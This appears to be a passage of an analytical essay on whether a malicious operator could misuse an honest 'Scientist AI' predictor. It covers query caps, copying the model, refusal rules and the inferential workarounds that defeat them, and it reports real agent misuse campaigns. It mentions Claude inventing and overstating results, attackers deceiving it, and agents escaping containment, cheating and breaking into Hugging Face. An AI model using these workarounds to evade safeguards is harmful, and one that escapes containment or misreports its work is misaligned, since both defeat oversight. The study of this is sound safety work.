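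The substitute would be less accurate, but the larger search could make up for it. Even if its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.7 with the true effects, searching a million plans would find a slightly better one than searching 1,000 with perfect forecasts, as long as the substitute stayed as reliable for plans unlike those it was trained on. Its forecasts would also be limited to the greenhouse. Copying a general predictor would take far more answers, and the provider would be much more likely to notice.

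A small substitute model trained on the predictor's outputs weakens query caps but doesn't remove them, because the operator still has to collect the training data from the provider and may want to return for more. Query caps, the provider's fees and its monitoring no longer apply once she holds the predictor's weights. She can then run as many queries as her computers can handle, paying only to run them, and no provider can see them.

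## Whether a scientific predictor can refuse questions about actions

A provider that can't recognise a malicious search by its size or pattern could refuse action-conditional queries. The grower's program ranks the answers to these queries, so refusing them would leave it with nothing to rank. But the provider would have to decide which questions are about actions, and honest scientists would lose the same answers.

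### Four kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, distinguishes questions about what people observe, what they do, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. A question about what an agent would do is a fourth kind, because its answer is a choice rather than the result of one.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Observational | A greenhouse had nights of 16 degrees last season. How likely is it that its crop exceeded 50 tonnes? |
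| Interventional | How likely is a crop above 50 tonnes if someone sets the nights to 16 degrees? |
| Counterfactual | This greenhouse had nights of 14 degrees and missed its target. Would it have reached the target at 16? |
| About an agent | What night temperature would an expert grower choose here? |

Bengio and colleagues define a causal model as one in which each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and some random noise. The equation for a greenhouse's heating might include the weather, since growers heat more when it is cold. An intervention on the heating replaces that equation with a set value and leaves the other equations alone, so the heating is no longer evidence about the weather. They apply the same rule to the Predictor's own answers. Supposing that the system releases an answer may change the Predictor's estimates about the future, but not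 about the past.

A counterfactual question also holds fixed the noise in one particular case, so forecasts alone may not answer it. Suppose 22 of every 100 greenhouses reach the target at 14 degrees and 31 of every 100 reach it at 16. If every greenhouse that succeeds at 14 would also succeed at 16, then 9 of the 78 that fail at 14 would have succeeded at 16, or about 12 per cent. If none of them would, the figure is 31 of the 78, or about 40 per cent. Both cases fit the same interventional answers. An operator planning ahead has little need for this detail, but a court deciding whether a broken heater ruined a crop does need it.

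Questions about agents overlap with the other kinds. For example, "Will patients take this drug if their doctor phones them?" is interventional and also about what people will do.

### Why science needs interventional questions

Some scientists could do much of their work without asking interventional questions. An astronomer who wants to know a star's mass, for example, doesn't plan to change it. But Fornasiere and colleagues' examples of useful questions include whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether a policy will cut carbon emissions. If sicker patients are more likely to take the drug, those who take it may die sooner than those who don't, even if it helps them. A doctor therefore needs to know what giving the drug would do, which is an interventional question. LawZero also includes causal claims, such as that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer, among the factual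 statements the system should handle.

Designing an experiment takes several interventional forecasts. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a chemist can run only one experiment. Experiment A gives a positive result with probability 0.9 under one theory and 0.1 under the other. For experiment B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. On average, A's result would remove 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about which theory is right, and B's would remove only 0.007 bits. To learn that A is the better choice, the chemist has to ask what would happen if she ran each one.

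The guardrail also relies on interventional questions, because it compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the Predictor learn to answer them correctly in training. They suggest training it on statements about interventions drawn from pieces of causal models, and on toy cases in which a prediction influences what it predicts.

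Even if a developer limits this training to interventions on the predictor's own answers, the predictor still has to learn to forecast the effects of people's actions, because an answer usually causes harm when someone acts on it. Since the model needs this ability, only the scaffold can refuse questions that use it.

### Working out the effect of an action from observations

Refusing interventional questions doesn't keep the answers secret, because statisticians have long estimated the effects of actions from observations. The usual tool is the adjustment formula:

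P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z).

Here z stands for the circumstances that influence both the action and the outcome. One finds the probability of the outcome for each set of circumstances, then averages these probabilities, weighted by how common each set is.

The table gives invented figures for a greenhouse where the only such circumstance is the weather.

| Weather | Share of weeks | Chance that growers heat strongly | Chance of good growth, strong heating | Chance of good growth, weak heating |
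|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Strong heating helps in both kinds of weather. But if the grower asks only how often good growth occurs at each level of heating, the answers are 0.46 for strong and 0.67 for weak, because most weeks with strong heating are cold. The adjustment formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64 for strong heating and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50 for weak. These are the interventional answers, and she got them from five observational ones, namely the share of cold weeks and the chance of good growth for each of the four combinations of heating and weather.

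The formula gives the right answer only if the circumstances in z account for every way the action and the outcome could be correlated without one causing the other. The circumstances must also exclude anything that the action changes. If the grower also adjusted for leaf temperature, for example, she would remove part of the effect of heating. Finally, every action must occur in all the circumstances. If no grower has ever risked weak heating in extreme cold, there are no records of what happens. A predictor that has learned how plants respond to cold can still extrapolate, but an honest answer will be less certain.

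An operator who asks about her own future actions has an advantage over a statistician with old records, who has to guess why other people acted as they did. She knows her own reasons and can include them in the query. If a coin toss decides the setting, the observational and interventional answers are the same because the coin has no connection with the weather, which is also why randomised trials work.

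Bengio and colleagues note that, more generally, one can treat an intervention as ordinary conditioning by adding a variable that describes how an outcome responds to its causes, although they leave the formal details for later. They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so questions about last year's greenhouses can reveal how next year's will respond. A provider therefore can't reliably identify questions about actions by looking for a particular symbol or a future-tense verb.

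The indirect method takes more queries. With 50 settings and ten kinds of weather, the grower needs 500 conditional probabilities and nine weather probabilities, or 509 queries instead of 50. Refusing interventional questions therefore makes a query cap roughly ten times as restrictive in this example, unless she can get some of the figures elsewhere, as she could with the weather probabilities from a weather service.

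### Reasoning backwards from success

The operator can also start from the outcome and ask which actions usually come before it. Suppose projects of a certain type succeed with probability 0.1. Action 1 occurs in 40 per cent of successes and in 10 per cent of all cases, while action 2 occurs in 20 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of all cases. Bayes' rule turns these figures into success rates:

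P(success | a) = P(a | success) × P(success) / P(a).

For action 1 this is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.4, and for action 2 it is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.05. Action 1 is only twice as common as action 2 among successful projects, but projects that use it succeed eight times as often. If the operator only wants to rank the actions, she doesn't need the overall success rate, because it is the same for both.

Some AI planners use this reversal deliberately, a method called planning as inference. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003), Hagai Attias treated actions as unknown variables, assumed that the goal would be reached, and calculated which actions were then most probable. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the most probable action given success is also the one most likely to succeed. The predictor instead starts from how often people take each action, so the operator has to divide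 each action's probability given success by that frequency, as above.

The method extends to plans with several steps. For each week, the grower could ask how common each of her 50 settings is among successful greenhouses that made the same earlier choices, then among all greenhouses that made those choices. The setting with the highest ratio of the first frequency to the second has the highest success rate, provided that growers follow their usual practice in the remaining weeks. A ten-week plan takes 1,000 queries, twice as many as a search that asks directly about success and keeps only the best partial plan.

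But an action's success rate doesn't always measure its effect. In an artificial planning model, only the planner's own assumptions determine which actions occur, so there is no hidden common cause. Real people choose actions for reasons that may also affect the outcome. In the heating example, strong heating occurs in 33 per cent of the weeks with good growth and 42 per cent of all weeks. The reversal gives strong heating a success rate of 0.46, compared with 0.67 for weak heating. A grower who trusted these figures would turn the heating down and reduce her chance of good growth from 0.64 to 0.50. She could avoid the mistake by doing the reversal separately for cold and mild weeks and then using the adjustment formula, but only if she knew that the weather mattered.

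The reversal is also unreliable for actions that hardly anyone has tried, because it divides one tiny probability by another. For example, a greenhouse heated to 35 degrees at night may have a broken thermostat, so the observation is as much evidence about the greenhouse as about the temperature. Refusing interventional questions therefore protects better against original plans than against familiar ones.

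### Four refusal rules

The table compares four rules a provider could adopt for refusing questions, applying each to the same six questions. The last three questions are suspect, although an insurer or a heating engineer might have a good reason to ask some of them.

| Question | Refuse all interventions | Refuse the asker's own actions | Fact mode, no questions about agents | Refuse the subject of crop damage |
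|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this drug help patients who take it? | Refused | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Will my crop exceed 50 tonnes if I keep the nights at 16 degrees? | Refused | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| Will more people get vaccinated if clinics open on Saturdays? | Refused | Answered | Refused | Answered |
| How often did greenhouses that lost their heating last winter lose their crop? | Answered | Answered | Answered | Refused |
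| Will a rival's crop fail if his heating goes off for a night? | Refused | Answered | Answered | Refused |
| What would an expert do to make a rival's crop fail? | Answered | Answered | Refused | Refused |

Refusing all questions about interventions does the most damage to science. The predictor could no longer answer the drug question, the vaccination question or the chemist's question about which experiment to run. Researchers and the operator could both recover some of the answers from observations, so the rule would most hinder the most original work, whether research or malicious plans. It would also still allow the question about the expert, which is only about what somebody would do and not about what would happen as a result.

 

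A narrower rule would refuse only questions about what the user might do. The toxin query in LawZero's example has this form, but the guardrail withholds the answer because of the predicted harm, not because of the question's form. The rule would achieve little, because users could rephrase their questions. Someone who wants to know what will happen if she sets her greenhouse thermostat to 16 degrees can ask about a similar greenhouse and get the same answer, since the result rarely depends on who sets the thermostat. When the result does depend on the person, as surgery depends on the surgeon's skill, the user can describe that person. The rule would mostly inconvenience honest users who ask in the most natural way, such as a doctor who asks what will happen if she changes a patient's dose.

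### Fact mode and questions about agents

Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two limits on users may be enough for a safe public interface. Users could query the system only in "fact mode", the language that contextualization reserves for known information, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. Another instance of the Scientist AI would filter out forbidden questions.

In fact mode, users can still ask about unproven hypotheses, because the system expresses them in the same form of language as established facts and estimates whether they are true. Users can't ask what a source would say. This should stop an operator from getting written advice by having the Predictor continue a text word by word. Historians and pollsters also couldn't ask some useful questions, since much of their work concerns what people have said or will say.

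Fact mode alone would not stop someone from asking what an expert would do in her position, because that can be asked as a question of fact. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate their ban on questions about agents with a question of this type, about an expert chemist. The ban stops the operator from asking what a capable agent would choose and then copying it. It leaves the other route open, because the grower's queries are about tomatoes rather than agents.

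The provider could interpret the ban more broadly and refuse any query about an agent's actions. That would stop the grower, but it would also rule out asking whether a drug helps patients who take it. Even a moderate interpretation could rule out the overview's own example of a climate policy. A carbon tax reduces emissions because drivers, companies and households change what they do, so a forecast of its effect is partly a forecast of their behaviour. The same problem would arise in economics, psychology and much of public health.

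A filter also can't rely on a question's wording to tell whether it is about actions. Whether a building permit will exist in March sounds like a question about a document, but the answer depends on how a council votes. The filter would have to judge what determines the outcome, which the Scientist AI might do reasonably well if its causal models are good.

A ban on forecasts of behaviour could still hinder an operator whose plan depends on persuading or outwitting people. Such plans need forecasts of how particular people will react, and observational data about those people may be scarce. The provider could keep part of this benefit by refusing questions about individuals and small groups while answering questions about large populations. The predictor would then answer a health service's question about Saturday clinics but not an operator's question about how one councillor would respond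 to a phone call. This rule would also prevent political scientists from asking about the small committees they study.

### Refusing by subject

A provider can also keep a list of dangerous subjects and refuse every question about them. Most of science would be unaffected, and the provider could update the list as it learned more. As with the guardrail, the refusals would mainly hinder people who work to prevent harm, such as the insurer and the heating engineer.

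This is the only one of the four rules that blocks all three suspect questions in the table. But a plan usually involves many subjects, most of them ordinary. An operator who gets no help with the forbidden part can still search for the best way to raise money, rent a building or hire staff. How much this matters depends on which part she finds hardest. If she already knows how to cause the damage and only needs to organise it, the rule barely affects her.

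### What statistical databases teach

Organisations that publish statistics about people faced a similar problem long before anyone proposed an honest predictor. They want to answer questions about groups without revealing anything about individuals, but answers that are harmless separately can reveal an individual's data when combined. Suppose an association of 20 growers will give the total harvest of any group but not that of a single member. If all 20 harvested 900 tonnes and the 19 other than Smith harvested 850, then Smith harvested 50.

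The association might respond by refusing questions about very small or very large groups. Someone could still ask about ten members including Smith and about the same group without him. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that users can almost always work around limits on group size by combining permitted questions.

Because probabilities obey fixed rules, a user can sometimes calculate a refused answer from permitted ones. Suppose the provider refuses to forecast whether a rival's tomato crop will fail if the greenhouse heating goes off, but answers questions about weather and botany. The predictor gives a probability of 0.3 that an unheated greenhouse will freeze, 0.9 that tomato plants die in a frost, and 0.05 that they die without one. The user can then calculate the refused answer as 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31.

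A database can reduce this problem by keeping a record of its answers and refusing any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected answer. When the answers are exact totals, a computer can check this by solving equations. The check is much harder for a predictor, because the user may have information that isn't in the provider's record. She may have learned the frost figures from a textbook and need only the temperature forecast. The provider would also need to know which answers to protect, and a list of subjects describes them only roughly.

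Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the association has published that three growers harvested 15 tonnes in total, and someone asks for the largest harvest. If the answer is 5, all three must have harvested 5, so the association refuses in order to protect them. But it would have answered if the largest harvest had been 6 or 7, so the user can infer from the refusal that everyone harvested 5.

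Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The database decides whether to refuse using only the user's questions and its earlier answers, which she already knows. It therefore refuses to give the largest harvest, whatever the figure is, because at least one possible answer would reveal too much. The user learns nothing from the refusal, but the database also refuses some questions whose real answers would have been harmless.

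A provider can apply each of the four refusal rules without looking at the answer, so a refusal reveals nothing about the answer that the user couldn't have worked out anyway. This is an advantage over a guardrail that checks each answer before releasing it.

### Coarse answers, vetted users and human review

Coarser answers would hinder some indirect methods more than others. If the provider rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, the adjustment formula still works fairly well, because an average of rounded numbers is usually close to the average of the exact ones. The reversal from success works much less well, because with 50 settings, each accounts for about 2 per cent of greenhouses on average, and the provider would report most of these shares as zero.

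With only a few common actions, though, the reversal can still work despite rounding. In the earlier example, the reported 40 per cent for action 1 could mean anything from 35 to 45, and the reported 10 per cent anything from 5 to 15. Action 1's success rate could then be as low as 0.12 or as high as 1, so the estimate is almost useless. But action 1 is at least 2.3 times as common among successes as among all cases, while for action 2 this ratio is at most 0.71, so the operator can still tell that action 1 is the better choice.

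The provider could also permit different kinds of question for different users. The public might get observational answers and interventional answers about large populations, while identity-checked laboratories could ask about specific actions in their own field. A lung clinic could then ask about drugs but not about power stations. This would allow more research than one rule for everybody, and a malicious person inside the clinic would get less help with plans outside medicine. Interdisciplinary research would be awkward, since a team studying how power cuts affect patients on ventilators would need access to both subjects.

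Letting the public ask only about large populations would hinder a search for a plan in a way that rounding doesn't, because a plan often has to fit the operator's own situation. Suppose half of all greenhouses are old and half are new. Keeping nights at 16 degrees succeeds in 60 per cent of old greenhouses and 20 per cent of new ones, while 18 degrees succeeds in 20 per cent of old ones and 60 per cent of new ones. Averaged over all greenhouses, both settings succeed 40 per cent of the time, so the answers don't help a grower choose. If her greenhouse is old and she can ask about old greenhouses alone, she learns that 16 degrees gives her a 60 per cent chance of success. The provider would have to decide how narrow a population a user may specify, and the database research suggests that a simple minimum size would not be enough. Any such limit would also block questions from doctors treating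 unusual patients.

Human reviewers can't read thousands of queries one at a time, but they could approve a whole search in advance. A drug company, for example, would submit the outcome it wants to forecast and its list of 10,000 compounds, much as researchers submit a study plan to an ethics committee. The scaffold could then refuse any query outside the approved plan. A malicious operator would have to disclose her goal and candidate actions or invent convincing false ones. This is a more serious obstacle than any rule about the form of a question, because the reviewer sees the purpose of the search as well as the individual queries.

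The reviewer would still have to find out what the applicant wants to do with the results. An application to forecast a greenhouse's yield under 50 settings looks the same whether the applicant wants the best setting or the worst. The reviewer would learn more by asking who owns the greenhouse than by studying the queries. For a new drug or a public policy, there may be no owner, so the reviewer would have to rely on the applicant's record and on whether other people could check how she used the answers.

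## What a malicious operator gains over using an existing AI agent

A malicious operator can use an existing AI agent instead of building one around a predictor. AI companies sell agents that write code, use websites and carry out long tasks, and anyone can download others for free. These agents already have a planning core, a proposer and some means of acting, so the operator only has to give them a goal. She would have reason to build a composite agent only if the predictor did some part of the work better than an existing agent.

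### How people have misused ready-made agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided which stolen data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

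As in the grower's arrangement, ordinary code kept the records and sent the model one task at a time. But Claude also proposed actions and carried them out, which the grower's predictor never does. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers also had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work to get it to take part. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity, banned their accounts and notified affected organisations.

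Outsiders can't easily check this account. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from the timing and volume of requests, which outsiders can't see, and its report lists no technical traces that others could look for in their own systems. The attribution is also uncertain. Transformer's early 2026 interview *Yoshua Bengio* describes the group as "allegedly" Chinese and state-sponsored.

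Anthropic has reported other such operations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, had already described a large extortion operation run with Claude Code. A year later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows how people and the model divided the work in three of them.

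| Operation | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage that Anthropic links to Russia, against more than 20 organisations | Set the aims and refined the automated workflows | Researched targets, ran much of the intrusion work and sorted the stolen data |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, against about 50 organisations | Built the system, used its results and took part in some intrusions | Looked for weaknesses and collected information, even while the operators were away |
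| A lone activist's campaign against European political parties and media | Chose the targets and directed the agents | Helped write the tools and managed other agents that did much of the work |

Anthropic says these are its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and they include only operations it caught. None of the three used Anthropic's most capable model classes.

In all these cases, people had a harmful aim and the agents helped them pursue it. Other incidents in 2026 had no malicious operator. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. In one incident he cites, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He suggests that imitation of human text and reinforcement learning caused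 this behaviour, and the Scientist AI's design is meant to avoid both. The design would not have removed the aim behind the espionage campaign, because that aim came from people.

The malicious operations described here all relied on agents that could use tools, and none used a pure predictor as a planning core. This is weak evidence that predictors are safe from misuse, since nobody could have misused the full Scientist AI, which doesn't exist yet.

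### Ready-made agents and predictors compared

The table compares a commercial agent with a search built around a hosted predictor, assuming that the predictor works as its designers hope.

| Criterion | Ready-made agent | Search around a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to assemble it | Little, because the scaffold is included | More, because the operator must supply the goal, proposals and means of acting |
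| Speed of each decision | Often one call to the model | Dozens or thousands of queries |
| Most suitable work | Hands-on tasks with quick feedback | Long-range choices with slow feedback |
| Refusals | Training and filters that respond to harmful requests | A guardrail that responds to predicted harm |
| Traces left with the provider | Requests, and many of the actions and results | Questions and answers |
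| Reliability | Can report false results with confidence | Calibrated probabilities |

The grower's loop takes only a few lines of code, so the extra skill lies mostly in deciding what to put into it. Someone using an existing agent can skip much of that. According to Anthropic, free software now reproduces much of the scaffolding behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Building a composite agent also takes orchestration, because the operator has to make separate parts work together, so it would suit people who are already dangerous better than beginners.

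An agent is also much faster than a predictor at hands-on work. Suppose the grower wants a program that opens and closes her greenhouse vents, and writing it takes 300 steps. An agent that spends five seconds on each step finishes in 25 minutes. If she has a predictor score 50 candidates at every step, she needs 15,000 queries, which take more than four hours at one query a second. Sending the queries in parallel would save time, but a cap of 1,000 queries a day would make the job take 15 days. She would also need a model to write the candidate pieces of code, and a model that can do that already has most of what a coding agent needs.

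Better forecasts add little to work such as fixing a program, where mistakes show up quickly. If each attempted fix independently has a 0.3 chance of working, ten attempts have a 97 per cent chance of including a success, and they might take ten minutes. But a grower choosing where to build a second greenhouse may need years to find out whether she chose well, and she can't afford to try ten sites. If her own judgment would lead her to a site with a 0.3 chance of success, and the predictor finds one with a 0.6 chance, the predictor doubles her chance of success. A malicious operator would similarly gain most from the predictor on decisions that she can make only once.

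In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described another feature that would help with such decisions. He wants the predictor to return a confidence interval with each probability, to show how uncertain the estimate is. Two sites might both score 0.6, but with an interval of 0.55 to 0.65 for one and 0.2 to 0.9 for the other. The grower could choose the first, or study the second before deciding. Bengio wants the intervals so that the guardrail can reject questions it can't answer reliably, but they would also show a malicious operator which plans rest on poor information.

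### A predictor as a checker for an agent

An operator can use both systems together. Suppose an agent searches suppliers' catalogues for the grower and reports 200 bargains, of which only 40 are real. Checking each one takes half an hour, so checking them all takes 100 hours. If the predictor gives a high probability to 36 of the real bargains and eight of the false ones, she can check just those 44 in 22 hours, missing four real bargains.

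An honest predictor could be valuable to a malicious operator even if it were a slow and awkward planning core. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had to check Claude's results, some of which were exaggerated or invented. A calibrated predictor that could see the same evidence would do some of that checking, so the operator would need people less often. The benefit would be smaller with an agent that already reported its results accurately, and agents may become more accurate without help from LawZero.

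The combined system would still face any refusals from its agent and predictor. An agent's provider can judge requests to act, which often reveal more about a harmful purpose than a question about a delivery or a permit does. It may also see what the agent did, as Anthropic did when it reconstructed the espionage campaign. A predictor's provider has to infer both the purpose and the actions from the questions. In either case, logs can point to the wrong person. Anthropic found operators using access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. None of this applies if both systems run on the operator's own machines.

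Several of these advantages assume that the predictor forecasts better than a good agent would. An operator can already ask an agent how likely a plan is to work, and nobody has shown that a Scientist AI of the same size would answer more accurately. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio predicted that it would, because it would learn what causes what and reason in steps that can be checked. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical, since the leading companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it made their models more capable. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand his proposal, and that competition left them little attention for a different method.

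Even if the predictor started ahead, it might lose its lead because, as Gwern argued, agents can choose which data to collect. Bengio suggested training the predictor on records of what agents did and what happened next, which would also make it better at hands-on work. LawZero plans to train small models with the Scientist AI method and compare their honesty and general capability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. These measures would not directly show how good the models were as planning cores, but LawZero could easily add a test in which both kinds of model score the same set of harmless plans.

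### LawZero's plan to build an agent

LawZero may eventually make part of this comparison obsolete. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next research step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI. The starting point is the grower's method of scoring actions, which his interviewer pointed out had once been raised as a criticism of the plan.

The difference is that LawZero's agent would have a safety goal as well. If G is the user's goal and S is the safety goal, it would look for an action with a high value of

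P(G and S | s, do(a)) = P(G | s, do(a)) × P(S | G, s, do(a)).

Suppose strong heating gives the grower a 0.5 chance of a large crop, but avoids overloading the village's electricity supply in only 60 per cent of those cases. Moderate heating gives her a 0.4 chance and avoids an overload in 95 per cent of those cases. Multiplying gives combined scores of 0.30 and 0.38, so an agent with both goals would choose moderate heating. An agent with only the crop goal would choose strong heating. A malicious operator with the predictor's weights would only have to leave S out of the score to get that agent.

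Bengio's safety argument for the agent also depends on who trains it. If somebody trains the action-choosing part separately, it can learn to find cases that the guardrail misjudges. LawZero would train that part and the guardrail in the same neural network, and keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail is uncertain. Bengio said that a completely adversarial case, in which someone else builds an agent to defeat the guardrail, is "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. A malicious operator who supplies her own action-choosing part is closer to that case than to the one LawZero hopes to solve.

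If the project succeeds, operators could get an agent with a better planning core without assembling it themselves. That would remove much of what makes a bare predictor awkward to misuse. But a commercial version would have the safety goal built in and run on its provider's machines, so an operator would face restrictions she could avoid by building her own agent.

### The case that the predictor is still a net gain

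Supporters can accept that people will misuse the Scientist AI and still think it would make the world safer. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio had become "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. Removing those goals would deal with incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Malicious operators already have agents, so the predictor would give them only the extra capability that comes from better forecasts.

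The design might also reduce some misuse. Bengio's 2025 launch statement, *Introducing LawZero*, lists intentional misuse among the dangers the organisation's research should make less likely. A guardrail that predicts the harm from an agent's next action can block that action whether the harmful aim came from the agent or from the person directing it. Bengio and colleagues add that misalignment may contribute to misuse when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of an AI despite its safety training.

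The argument depends on what happens to existing agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk of a disaster is 2 per cent from agents with hidden goals and 1 per cent from misuse. If predictors replaced most agents, the risk from hidden goals might fall to 0.5 per cent while the risk from misuse rose to 2 per cent, and the total would fall from 3 to 2.5 per cent. But if companies kept selling the same agents alongside predictors, the risk from hidden goals might fall only to 1.8 per cent, and the same rise in misuse would bring the total to 3.8 per cent. In this second case, the inconvenience of using a predictor wouldn't protect anyone, because a malicious operator could use an existing agent instead.

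LawZero wants to start with guardrails partly because Bengio doesn't expect agents to disappear. Another advantage of guardrails is that an agent's user would find out whether an action had been blocked, but wouldn't need to see the predictor's probabilities or send it thousands of questions. The net-gain argument is therefore much stronger for a predictor inside a company's guardrail than for one that outsiders can query. LawZero wants both, since it also expects the system to help researchers generate hypotheses and make discoveries.

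Wiblin summarises two objections from critics who doubt that the benefits will arrive in time, that the approach may be less technically solid in practice and that frontier AI is advancing too quickly and expensively for LawZero to catch up. If the critics are right, the Scientist AI would do little about hidden goals. It would probably add little to misuse either, because an operator would have no reason to prefer a predictor that forecast worse than the agents available at the time.

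### The case that it raises the ceiling

The opposing argument is that a much better forecaster could improve the most capable groups' decisions about what to target and when to go ahead. In the documented operations, people still made those decisions, and the AI mostly saved labour by letting small teams work faster and against more targets.

Small improvements in judgment compound over a long project. Suppose a plan has eight stages and fails if any one of them fails. If a group relying on its own judgment has a 0.7 chance of success at each stage, the whole plan has a 0.7^8, or about 6 per cent, chance. If better forecasts help the group choose an option with a 0.85 chance at every stage, the plan's chance rises to about 27 per cent, nearly five times as high. Better forecasts would barely improve some stages for a group that lacked money or staff, so the argument applies mainly to organisations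 that already have the means to carry out large plans.

How much more a malicious operator could achieve than with an existing AI agent depends largely on how well the predictor could forecast what rivals, voters and officials will do. Governments and companies could also use the predictor to find their own weaknesses first, but they would have to prepare for many possible plans because an attacker needs only one that works.

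Bengio shares part of this concern. He told 80,000 Hours he now thinks a small group using powerful AI to take control, perhaps of the whole world, is probably more likely than people losing control of the AI itself. He thinks this partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent loss of control, so someone who doubts the Scientist AI would have less reason to agree. He was talking about powerful AI in general rather than predictors in particular.

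Bengio's answer to misuse is mostly political. Goldman reports that LawZero appointed a board partly to help decide whom to work with and how to share its research, so that the technology doesn't become "a tool of domination". The board's control over what LawZero releases wouldn't stop another developer from building a similar predictor from the published theory. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. They would check each other's compliance, and no single government would control the most advanced systems.

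Bengio's interviewer objected that a coalition of ten or twenty governments could oppress everyone else, or that one member could take it over, whereas a company at least has no army. Bengio replied that the coalition could begin with democracies that had agreed on clear rules, and that collective decisions would be more likely to survive one bad member. He admitted that he couldn't guarantee it would work. Such a coalition would be particularly vulnerable to misuse of a predictor, because its members would include some of the few organisations with enough money, staff and patience to benefit from much better long-range plans.
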